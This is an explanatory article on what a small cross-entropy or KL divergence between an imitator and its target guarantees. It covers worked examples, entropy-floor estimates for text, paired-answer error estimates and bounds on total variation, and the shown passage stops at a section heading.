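# What a small cross-entropy or KL divergence between an imitator and its target guarantees

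## What is compared when a model is trained to imitate a target?

Imitation is one of the simplest ways to train a machine learning model. Developers collect questions and a target's answers to them, then adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. The target may be one person, a team, all the people who wrote a body of text, or another model. When the target is another model, or a slow system that the developers want to replace with a fast one, the method is usually called distillation, with the target as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. The practice is common in industry. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Chinese organisations train domestic models on the output of leading American ones.

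Developers normally judge the copy by its cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the target's own unpredictability and the imitator's error. Only the error matters for judging the copy, so we first need to separate the two.

### Queries, answers and the loss

Here x is a query and y is a whole answer to it. Queries come from a query distribution, which is whatever process supplies the training and test questions. Given x, the target answers y with probability P(y|x), and the imitator does so with probability Q(y|x). If the target is a person, P reflects the fact that they would not always answer the same question the same way on different days. If the target is a crowd, P also reflects differences between people.

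Each training example pairs a query x with the target's answer y. The loss on one pair is −ln Q(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability Q(y|x) that the imitator gave to that answer. The loss is 0 if this probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is 1/2, about 4.6 if it is 1/100, and infinite if it is 0. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the data.

Minimizing cross-entropy on a data set is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, an old statistical method. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) show that the parameters with the lowest cross-entropy also have the highest likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to all the recorded answers. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and flipping the sign and dividing by the number of answers gives the average loss.

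### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Fix one query for the moment and drop x from the notation. Three quantities matter, and each is an average over the answers that the target gives:

- Entropy of the target: H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)
- Cross-entropy: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)
- Forward KL divergence: D(P||Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Entropy is the average surprise of the target's answers to someone who knows the target's probabilities. It is zero for a target that always answers the same way and grows as the answers spread out. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the same answers to someone who believes the imitator's probabilities. The KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, is the average over those answers of the log ratio, the logarithm of the target's probability for an answer divided by the imitator's. With natural logarithms, all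 three are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The identity that connects them takes one line. For any single answer,

−ln Q(y) = −ln P(y) + ln [P(y) / Q(y)].

Averaging both sides over the target's answers gives

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P||Q).

The loss on each query equals the target's entropy plus the forward KL, so the expected loss over queries equals the target's average entropy plus the average forward KL. If the target always gives the same answer to a given query, its entropy is zero and the loss is entirely the imitator's error.

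The error term can never be negative, a result that goes by the name of Gibbs' inequality. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Put z = Q(y)/P(y) and average over the answers that the target can give:

−D(P||Q) = Σ P(y) ln [Q(y) / P(y)] ≤ Σ P(y) [Q(y) / P(y) − 1] = Σ Q(y) − Σ P(y) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because P's probabilities for those answers add up to 1, while Q's add up to at most 1 (the imitator may assign some probability to answers that the target never gives). The two sides are equal only if Q matches P on every answer. An imitator therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the target's probabilities exactly. Always giving the target's most likely answer leads to a higher loss whenever the target sometimes answers differently.

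The target's entropy does not depend on the imitator, so training that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. When no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target, the best achievable model is the one closest to the target in forward KL. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* warns that another measure of closeness would in general pick out a different model.

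One such measure is the reverse KL, which exchanges the roles:

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y) / P(y)].

Reverse KL averages over the imitator's answers. It is also zero only for a perfect copy, but it is much harder to estimate. A large sample of the target's answers is enough to estimate the cross-entropy, and so to train on forward KL. Reverse KL requires the target's probability for each answer the imitator produces, which we can't observe directly when the target is a person.

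Entropy and excess are easier to separate in distillation from another model, because the teacher can supply its probabilities along with its answers. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the standard objective as the forward KL from teacher to student, summed over the training inputs. With a human target, developers see only the total loss, and Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that the loss alone does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess.

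### An example with three answers

Suppose a query has three possible answers. The target gives them with probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the imitator has learned Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Answer | P | Q | −ln P | −ln Q | Log ratio ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.154 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.609 | 1.204 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 |

Weighting each column by P gives the three quantities:

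- Entropy: 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802 nats
- Cross-entropy: 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.829 nats
- Forward KL: 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.2 × 0.405 + 0 = 0.027 nats

The identity holds, since the entropy of 0.802 and the KL divergence of 0.027 add up to the cross-entropy of 0.829. About 97 per cent of the loss comes from the target's own randomness, and a perfect imitator would still score 0.802. The log ratio for B is negative because the imitator gives B a higher probability than the target does. When B turns up, the imitator therefore scores better than a perfect copy would. By Gibbs' inequality, such gains can never, on average, outweigh the losses on other answers.

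The reverse KL flips the sign of each log ratio and weights it by Q, which gives −0.6 × 0.154 + 0.3 × 0.405 + 0 = 0.029 nats. The two directions nearly agree here because Q is close to P on every answer. They can differ more when Q is far from P on some answers.

The forward KL can also be read in terms of data compression. Storing a long run of the target's answers takes about 1.157 bits per answer with the best code for P, and about 1.195 bits with the best code for Q. The difference, about 0.039 bits, is the forward KL converted to bits. It is the extra storage needed per answer when the code is based on the imitator's probabilities instead of the target's.

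### Why iterated amplification depends on the copy

How much a gap of this size matters depends on how the imitator is used. It matters a lot in iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. Iterated amplification is an approach to scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

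A person gets a hard question, breaks it into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model, and composes an answer from the replies. Asked to compare two designs for a transit system, say, the person might have copies estimate the costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly. The person and the copies together make up the amplified system. It is slow, but with luck it does somewhat better than the model alone. Developers then train the model to predict the amplified system's answers, so that it can produce in one go what used to take a person and several calls. That is the distillation step. The person next works with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an essay critical of the scheme, puts the recursion in one line, with H for the human and Aₙ for the model after n rounds:

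Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. With five subquestions to each question and six levels of delegation, the lowest level would have 15,625 questions. Nobody could run such a team for every query, so a trained copy stands in for everything below the top level. Each round therefore relies on the previous copy being good.

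Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. They note that the experiments don't show whether people can break up real problems in this way. On one of the problems, they also tracked accuracy by how many levels of decomposition a question needed. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. The amplified system, in turn, was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was on questions needing one less level, because it needs several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own. These losses occurred in a setting where every question had a definite answer that the experimenters could check.

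The critical essay raises no real objection to distillation and treats whether it works as an empirical question. It mentions only that the step could introduce small noise and error. Whether small errors are tolerable depends on what "small" means, so it helps to be precise about what people mean by a good copy.

### Three meanings of a faithful copy

A "faithful copy" can mean a model that behaves like the target on average over sampled queries, one that does so on every query, or one that works by the same internal mechanism. The questions below are about these three meanings, in that order.

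The loss measures average agreement. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) measured agreement in two ways: how often student and teacher share the same top answer, and the average forward KL from teacher to student. They keep both separate from accuracy because accurate models agree often even when they are unrelated. Two models that answer 80 and 90 per cent of a test correctly must agree on at least 70 per cent of it. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled a student from an unrelated teacher by the same procedure. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from both students being good at the task and is little evidence of copying. A student can also improve at its task without becoming much more like its teacher. In distilled language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity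 Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed.

Per-query fidelity means agreement on every individual query, including rare ones and ones that no sample contained. This is a stronger requirement than average fidelity, because a copy that is close on every query is close on average under any query distribution, while a copy that is close on average under one distribution may not be under another. In iterated amplification, the person needs a good reply to each particular subquestion, and subquestions may be quite unlike the questions that users ask. Christiano and colleagues therefore require a training distribution broad enough to cover the subquestions as well, and they leave its construction to the system's designer.

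Mechanism fidelity is how closely the copy's way of reaching answers matches the target's. In iterated amplification, the two differ by design. One toy problem was to find where an item ends up after a given shuffle of 64 items is applied many times. The hand-written algorithm found the result of twelve shuffles by working out six and then six more, and it split those smaller problems in the same way. The trained network has no such recursive structure. Christiano and colleagues write that the procedure it learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training", and that it may pick up shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often wasteful. It is less welcome to anyone who trusted the original system because a person chose each subquestion and weighed each reply.

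## Can the loss show how far the imitator is from a perfect copy?

The loss alone cannot show how far the imitator is from a perfect copy, because it also includes the target's entropy. The imitator in the three-answer example scored 0.829 nats, and only 0.027 of that was error. Suppose another imitator also scores 0.83, but its target always gives the same answer to the same query. That target has zero entropy, so the whole loss is error. The imitator gives the right answer a typical probability of e^−0.83, or about 0.44. If that probability is the same on every query, more than half of the answers it samples are wrong.

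The loss does set an upper limit on the forward KL when the answers come from a discrete set, such as strings of text, because entropy is then never negative. An imitator with a loss of 0.01 nats per answer has a forward KL of at most 0.01 nats, even if the target's entropy is unknown. But the loss can be that low only if the target is almost perfectly predictable.

Comparing two imitators' losses is safer, because the target's entropy cancels out if both face the same test queries. The difference between their losses then equals the difference between their KL divergences. The worse imitator's KL divergence is at least this difference, because the target's entropy can't be higher than the better imitator's loss.

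More data of the same kind doesn't reduce the remaining uncertainty. Suppose two targets answer yes-or-no questions. The first flips a fair coin each time it is asked. The second flipped a fair coin for every possible question in advance, wrote down the results, and always answers from that list. If no question comes up twice, the two targets produce data with the same statistics. An imitator that gives "yes" a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on both. It is a perfect copy of the first target, but it predicts the second target's answers no better than chance.

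We can rule out the list only by assuming something about the target, for example that similar questions have similar answer probabilities. More generally, with one answer per query, nobody can tell how close a model is to its target without such assumptions, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) states, citing a 2020 paper by Barber.

### Estimates of the floor for text

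For a model that imitates written text, the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy of the text, which is unknown. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes this minimum as the entropy of the output given the input, so it depends on the input the imitator receives as well as on the target. A doctor's replies may be quite hard to predict from patients' messages alone, but much easier to predict when the model also has the patients' records. The paper separates uncertainty that extra context could remove from uncertainty that no context could, such as differences in taste between readers of a poem.

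Claude Shannon first estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a passage, and got about 1 bit per character. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, got a similar figure by running the model Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit. Its loss was 2.56 nats per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is roughly 1 bit per character at three to four characters per token. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy whether the true figure is 0.9 bits or 0.3, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks that the entropy is close to 1 bit.

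The true figure may be a good deal lower if the reader has seen enough of the text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) ran four models on web pages and measured how the loss changed as the models saw more of the preceding text. The loss was still slowly falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. They note that this fits an old conjecture that the entropy per character might shrink to zero as the context grows. On poems, the loss did seem to reach a plateau.

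Three of the four models had almost the same loss beyond 1,000 characters. All three are transformers and may share the same shortcomings, so their similar losses don't show that they were close to the lowest possible loss.

The other common method is to train models of many sizes, fit a curve to their losses and read off where the curve would end. The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

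where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the training runs behind their Chinchilla model and found E to be about 1.69 nats per token. Two years later Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data that they had reconstructed from the original paper's figures, and got about 1.82. For a model with a loss of 2.0 on the same text, that correction cuts the estimated error from 0.31 nats per token to 0.18.

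Newer estimates are no more certain. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the losses of 77 public models and 98 small models of their own on web text from August 2026. They use a fitted floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is an assumed floor anchored to a strong model, V4-Pro. They call uncertainty about the floor their most important limitation. The fitted floor is about 0.46 bits per byte, less than half of Shannon's figure, though it is for different text and with much more context.

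The range matters a lot for judging any particular model. The largest in one of their model families, Delphi, has 9.7 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte over three training runs. How much of that is error depends on the floor:

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Error (nats per byte) | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.186 | 42% |
| 0.317 | 0.129 | 29% |
| 0.334 | 0.113 | 25% |

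The comparison rule above doesn't require a floor. On the same text, the largest Delphi model has a loss of 0.446 nats per byte and the smallest has a loss of 0.665, so at least 0.219 of the smallest model's loss is error. Averaging the log-probabilities from the largest model's three training runs and renormalizing lowers the loss to 0.435, so at least 0.011 of the largest model's loss is also error.

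This is a very loose minimum, because pooling removes only the errors on which the runs disagree. Even after adjusting for the small number of runs, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement accounts for only about 14 per cent of the error if the floor is 0.334. The share is smaller if the floor is lower. The three runs share the rest of the error.

### Why a fitted floor is an assumption

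Curves with very different floors can fit nearly the same losses. Suppose that the loss of a model with N billion parameters is 0.30 + 0.20 N^−0.2. A second curve, 0.25 + 0.25 N^−0.143, gives the same loss at 1 billion parameters and again at about 100 billion. Between those sizes, the two curves differ by at most about 0.004. To tell a floor of 0.30 from one of 0.25 in this range, we would need measurements more precise than that, from models that differ only in size. For comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues discard a training run from the Pythia family only if its loss is more than 0.01 above the median for its size.

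Researchers also have to choose which formula to fit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried two. In one, a model's total error follows a power law in its size. In the other, the error that remains after pooling follows one power law and the disagreement between runs follows another. Both fit the existing models about equally well, and only larger models could distinguish them. Majumdar derives another formula, in which the loss depends on whichever of model size and data is scarcer, and the usual sum is only a special case.

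Even the right formula would give the floor only for the experiment's conditions. The public models in the ensemble study used at most 1,024 tokens of each passage. The experiments on English show that text becomes more predictable with more context than that, so models with a longer context would have a lower floor.

A measured loss below a proposed floor, under the same conditions, therefore refutes that floor, but no measured loss can confirm one. Until models get close enough for the curve to flatten visibly, a fitted floor is an extrapolation that assumes the present trend will continue in a particular form.

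### Why the imitator's own entropy does not help

A language model's own entropy is easy to compute, because the model supplies a probability for every possible next token, but it can't stand in for the target's entropy when measuring how good a copy is. For a fully trained model, the loss minus the model's own entropy is always about zero, whether the copy is good or bad. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove why in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*.

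At each position in a text, the model computes a score z(y), called a logit, for every possible next token y. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, Q(y) = exp z(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp z(y) over all tokens. The surprise of a token is then

−ln Q(y) = ln Z − z(y).

Averaging this over the model's own probabilities gives its entropy, and averaging it over the target's gives the cross-entropy. Writing E_Q and E_P for the two averages,

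H(Q) = ln Z − E_Q[z] and H(P, Q) = ln Z − E_P[z].

So the entropy and the loss differ only in the average logit.

Now multiply every logit by 1 + ε, for some small number ε. A positive ε makes the model more confident everywhere, and a negative one makes it less so. The loss changes at the rate E_Q[z] − E_P[z] when ε is zero. A language model can make this change by rescaling its last layer, so training has already had the chance to exploit it. At a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer change the loss to first order, the rate must average to zero over the training data. The two average logits are then equal, and so are the entropy and the loss:

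average H(Q) = average H(P, Q) = average H(P) + average D(P||Q).

The imitator's entropy exceeds the target's by exactly the forward KL. Training with reverse KL doesn't guarantee this and often lowers the imitator's entropy instead.

In the three-answer example, the imitator's probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.898 and a loss of 0.829. The entropy and loss differ, so training had not finished. Multiplying the logits by about 1.24 changes the probabilities to (0.65, 0.28, 0.07) and brings both the entropy and the loss to 0.820. The target's entropy is still 0.802, and the forward KL is now about 0.019. Someone who could see only the imitator's entropy and loss might wrongly conclude from their equality that nothing was left to learn.

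The gap can be much larger than this. Johnson and colleagues give an example with coins, to which we add numbers. Each query is a coin, and the answer is how it lands. In the first case, all the coins are fair. In the second, half of them land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, and the imitator can't tell which kind it is looking at. In both cases, the imitator does best by giving heads a probability of one half.

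| | All coins fair | Two kinds of biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Imitator's entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Target's entropy | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.368 |

The imitator is well calibrated in both cases: when it gives heads a probability of one half, the coin lands heads half the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that calibration alone makes the loss equal to the average entropy, and that a very poor model can be calibrated. Their example is a model that ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language.

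The proof covers a model at a stationary point, on its own training data, and developers usually stop training large models before reaching one. Zucchet and Linderman checked the result on OLMo 2, a family of open models with published training data. They compared entropy and loss for different model sizes before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Entropy and loss were nearly equal on the data each model had last trained on. They were also nearly equal on the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning, which the theory doesn't imply. After fine-tuning, they were no longer nearly equal on the original training data. Results for eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, also matched the prediction.

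If the loss is higher than the entropy on new queries, that still shows the model is overconfident there, and making it less confident would lower the loss. Scheibner and colleagues found such a gap for one of their four models, Qwen3. They caution that a good fit to the true distribution is only one possible explanation for the close agreement between entropy and loss at long contexts in the other three. Another is that training by itself pushes the two together, as the proof shows.

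### Comparing log-probabilities when the target is a model

The problem largely disappears if the target is a model that reports its own probabilities. Developers can then calculate the forward KL directly as the average log ratio. They draw queries from the query distribution, let the target answer each one, and work out the log-probability of every answer under both models. For n answers, the estimate is

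D(P||Q) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ln P(y|x) − ln Q(y|x)].

The floor does not appear in the formula because the first term measures how improbable the target's answers are under its own distribution. Individual log ratios can be negative, as with answer B earlier, and so can their average over a small sample.

The estimate can require many samples when the divergence is small. In the three-answer example, the average log ratio is 0.027, but the log ratios for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.22. It would take about 6,800 answers to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the divergence.

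Rare answers are harder to deal with. Suppose the target gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times, and the imitator's probability for it is so low that the log ratio is 100. This answer alone contributes 0.01 nats to the divergence. A sample of 1,000 answers would miss it about nine times out of ten, and we couldn't tell from such a sample that the answer exists.

For text, developers can reduce the noise by computing the divergence at each position from both models' full next-token probabilities, instead of relying on the one token that the target chose. This works because the forward KL between whole answers is the sum of the forward KLs between next-token predictions, averaged over answers that the target wrote (Zucchet and Linderman). The text before each position must still come from the target.

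Many developers save computation by keeping only the k most likely tokens at each position. They can drop the other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If k is 1, both models then give their one remaining token a probability of 1, and the measured divergence is always zero. Developers can instead lump the other tokens together as a single extra outcome, which can still understate the divergence but never overstates it. Keeping only A in the three-answer example and lumping B with C gives 0.022 nats, compared with a true value of 0.027.

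The answers must also be a fair sample from the target that the developers care about. Zucchet and Linderman sampled their teacher models without the usual truncation of unlikely tokens, because the forward KL is an average over the teacher's full distribution. But they also dropped every solution that had not reached a final answer within 4,096 tokens, which left about two thirds of the solutions and biased the set towards problems that the teacher solves concisely. A divergence measured on such a set describes how well the student copies the teacher's shorter solutions.

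When the real target is human writing, a larger model can stand in for it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this to estimate errors on individual passages, for example using Qwen2.5-72B as the reference for smaller Qwen models. They note that the size of the results depends on the choice of reference. The smaller models may also share errors with the reference, which don't show up in the comparison.

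### Asking twice when the target is a person

People can't report the probabilities of their own answers, but they can answer a question more than once, which is enough to distinguish cases that look the same from single answers. In the coin example, if each coin is flipped twice, fair coins give matching results half the time, while coins that land heads 90 or 10 per cent of the time give matching results with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

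For answers with two possible values, the reason takes two lines of algebra. Write y for the answer, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, p for the target's true probability of heads and q for the imitator's. With one answer, the average squared error is

average of (y − q)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p),

which mixes the imitator's error with the coin's own randomness. With two independent answers to the same query, we can multiply the two errors instead of squaring one:

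average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = (p − q)².

The randomness averages out because the chance parts of the two answers are independent. With q at one half, a matching pair contributes 0.25 and a mismatched pair −0.25. The fair coins average 0. The biased coins average 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16, which is 0.4², the square of each biased coin's distance from one half.

Johnson and colleagues turn this idea into a training method that also works for text. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking. The method has four steps:

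1. Collect two independent answers to each query, for instance from two randomly chosen experts.
2. Train the model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first.
3. When the trained model produces an answer of its own, record the probability that it gave to that answer.
4. Show the model this answer as if an expert had given it, and record the probability that an independent second expert would give the same one.

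If the probability rises between steps 3 and 4, the model has learned something about the query from the supposed expert, so it didn't know the target's distribution to begin with. Write Q(y) for the first probability and Q(y|y) for the second. For a model that is calibrated on pairs, Johnson and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between its probability for y and the target's is

V(y) = Q(y) × [Q(y|y) − Q(y)].

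For the fair coins, seeing one flip doesn't change the probability of heads on the next flip, so V is 0. For the biased coins, seeing one flip of heads raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.82, so V = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, as before.

A small V also gives a confidence interval. If V is 0.0001 for every coin to which the model gives even odds, at least 95 per cent of those coins have a true probability of heads within 0.045 of one half. This guarantee applies to the group, so any particular coin may be an exception.

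The ratio of the same two probabilities can be used to test for answers that the target would never give. Johnson and colleagues call these statistical hallucinations, and they define confidence as C(y) = Q(y) / Q(y|y). Among the answers that a calibrated model gives, the share of such hallucinations is at most 1 minus the average confidence. Suppose half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. A model that can't distinguish them gives heads a probability of 0.5, and raises it to 1 after seeing the coin land heads. Its confidence is 0.5, so at most half of its guesses should be impossible, and exactly half are.

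Pairs of answers also give a lower bound on the forward KL. The two answers are independent once the query is fixed, so showing the imitator the first can't push its loss on the second below the target's entropy. The forward KL is therefore at least as large as the drop in the imitator's loss on the second answer when it sees the first. For the biased coins, seeing the first answer lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.471 nats, so the forward KL is at least 0.222. The true value is 0.368. This is the same rule as for comparing two imitators, and it holds even for a badly calibrated model.

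#### How well the method works

The task in Johnson and colleagues' first experiment was to predict how people's labels for small, ambiguous photographs would be distributed. More than 50 people had labelled each photograph, so the researchers could check the predictions directly. They trained on two randomly chosen labels at a time.

The better of their two models estimated its average squared error at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. A conventional ensemble of eight networks, which measures uncertainty by how much its members' predictions differ, estimated 0.014 when the actual figure was 0.053. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding extra classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The paired model's estimate rose to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its error rose to 0.148, because the eight networks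 were making the same mistakes and their predictions differed little.

In a second experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. The training data contained more questions about early digits than later ones. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and one of its guesses was "Sure, that's six". It gave this sentence a probability of about 0.8 per cent, which is a poor guide to whether the statement is true, since even a true statement can be phrased in many ways. After seeing the same sentence as a supposed expert answer, the model raised the probability to about 3.2 per cent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a confidence of 0.25. Filtering answers by confidence let through fewer false statements than filtering by probability, and did at least as well as grouping answers by meaning.

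Confidence should never exceed 1, but the language model's sometimes did, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly after a garbled first answer. The formulas for V and C assume calibration over all possible pairs of answers, which is hard to achieve when the answers are sentences. For yes-or-no answers, Johnson and colleagues avoid this assumption by using a separate set of paired answers to correct the model's error estimates. The resulting guarantee holds for any model and any target but, like the other guarantees, it applies to queries drawn at random, not to any particular query.

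In the third experiment, a model imitates experts who cross a frozen lake on a grid. The experts always know where the lake's one unsafe patch is, but the model sees it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would lead the model to cross at random when the patch is hidden. With paired demonstrations that share an unsafe patch, the model's confidence in paths across the lake drops when it can't see the patch, and the filter leaves only paths around the lake.

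The result depends on what is held fixed across the two answers. Both experts faced the same patch, so the method counts the patch's location as information the model lacked. If each expert had faced a different patch, the method would have counted the same differences between paths as randomness in the target.

#### Why the second answer has to be new

Most existing data sets have only one answer per query, and using each answer twice does not replace a second one. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves this. It extends the paired method to numerical answers and measures the model's ignorance by the covariance between its two predictions. If the second training answer is a copy of the first, this covariance equals the total uncertainty, which is the target's randomness plus the model's ignorance. The covariance is 0.25 for both the fair and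 the biased coins, so it can't separate the two parts. All of it is randomness for the fair coins, but for the biased ones 0.09 is randomness and 0.16 is ignorance.

The same problem can arise in a milder form with a real person. Someone who remembers their first reply may repeat it to be consistent, so the two answers match more often than independent ones would. The method would count the extra agreement as error by the imitator, and so overstate that error. Asking two different people avoids this, but the target is then the group they come from, and the imitator's distance from either person remains unknown.

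## If the divergence is known to be small, what follows?

If the developers know that the forward KL is small, say 0.02 nats per answer, they can conclude that the target and the imitator assign nearly the same probability to every event, including events that nobody thought to check. An event here is any set of answers, such as all answers that recommend surgery, or all programs that pass a certain test. The guarantee does not limit how much damage a rare answer can do.

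### From KL to total variation

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The two formulas agree because the event with the largest gap consists of the answers that are more likely under P than under Q, and P's total excess over Q on those answers equals its total shortfall on the rest. In the three-answer example, where P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), only answer A is more likely under P, so the distance is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

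Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the KL divergence:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P||Q) / 2).

For the three-answer example, the bound is √(0.0268/2) = 0.116, slightly above the true 0.1.

The proof that Canonne (2022) gives in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* reduces the problem to two outcomes. Take any event S, with probability a under the target and b under the imitator, and record only whether S happened. The KL divergence between the two yes-or-no records is

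d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

The divergence d(a, b) can't exceed D(P||Q). This is because D(P||Q) equals d(a, b) plus the average divergence that remains once we know whether S happened, which is never negative by Gibbs' inequality.

The other half of the proof shows that d(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)². If a stays fixed and the imitator's probability x moves from a to b, the divergence starts at zero and changes at the rate (x − a)/[x(1 − x)]. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the size of this rate is at least 4|x − a|, and integrating from a to b gives a divergence of at least 2(a − b)². If S is the event with the largest gap between a and b, then D(P||Q) ≥ 2 TV², which is Pinsker's inequality rearranged.

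In the example, both steps lose little. Recording only whether the answer is A reduces the divergence from 0.0268 to 0.0216, and the second step replaces that with 2 × 0.1², which is 0.02.

The guarantee is weaker than it might look because the bound on TV scales with the square root of the KL. The developers have to cut the KL by a factor of a hundred to cut the bound by a factor of ten. The constant in the bound can't be improved, because some pairs of distributions nearly reach the bound. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time have a TV of 0.1 and a KL of 0.0204, for which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.101.

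#### Larger divergences

Pinsker's inequality is useless once the KL reaches 2, since TV is at most 1 anyway. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published an alternative in the 1970s that always gives some information:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−D(P||Q))).

| KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
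| 2 | 1 (no information) | 0.930 |
| 5 | above 1 (no information) | 0.997 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the better bound up to a KL of about 1.6, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the better one above that. Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is never more than √2 times Pinsker's, so it is a good choice for someone who wants to remember only one of them. Igor Vajda found a sharper but more complicated inequality, which gives a bound of about 0.90 at a KL of 2.

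A bound of 0.93 is a weak guarantee, but it does mean that the distributions overlap, so nobody can always tell from one answer whether the imitator or the target produced it.

The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality goes through another measure of distance, the squared Hellinger distance:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))² = 2 − 2B, where B = Σ √(P(y) Q(y)).

The sum B, called the Hellinger affinity, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answers in common. (Some authors halve H² so that it runs from 0 to 1.) The proof has two steps:

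1. The smaller of P(y) and Q(y), summed over all answers, is 1 − TV, and the larger is 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least B², so 1 − TV² ≥ B².
2. B is the average of √(Q/P) over the target's answers. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is −D(P||Q)/2. So B² ≥ e^(−D(P||Q)).

The squared Hellinger distance therefore satisfies H² ≤ D(P||Q), and TV lies between H²/2 and √(1 − B²). In the three-answer example, B is 0.993 and H² is 0.014, so TV must lie between 0.007 and 0.118.

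All these bounds also hold for averages over queries. If we treat a query and its answer as one outcome, the KL and TV of the pair are the averages of their values on individual queries. An average KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the average TV to 0.1.

### Scores between 0 and 1

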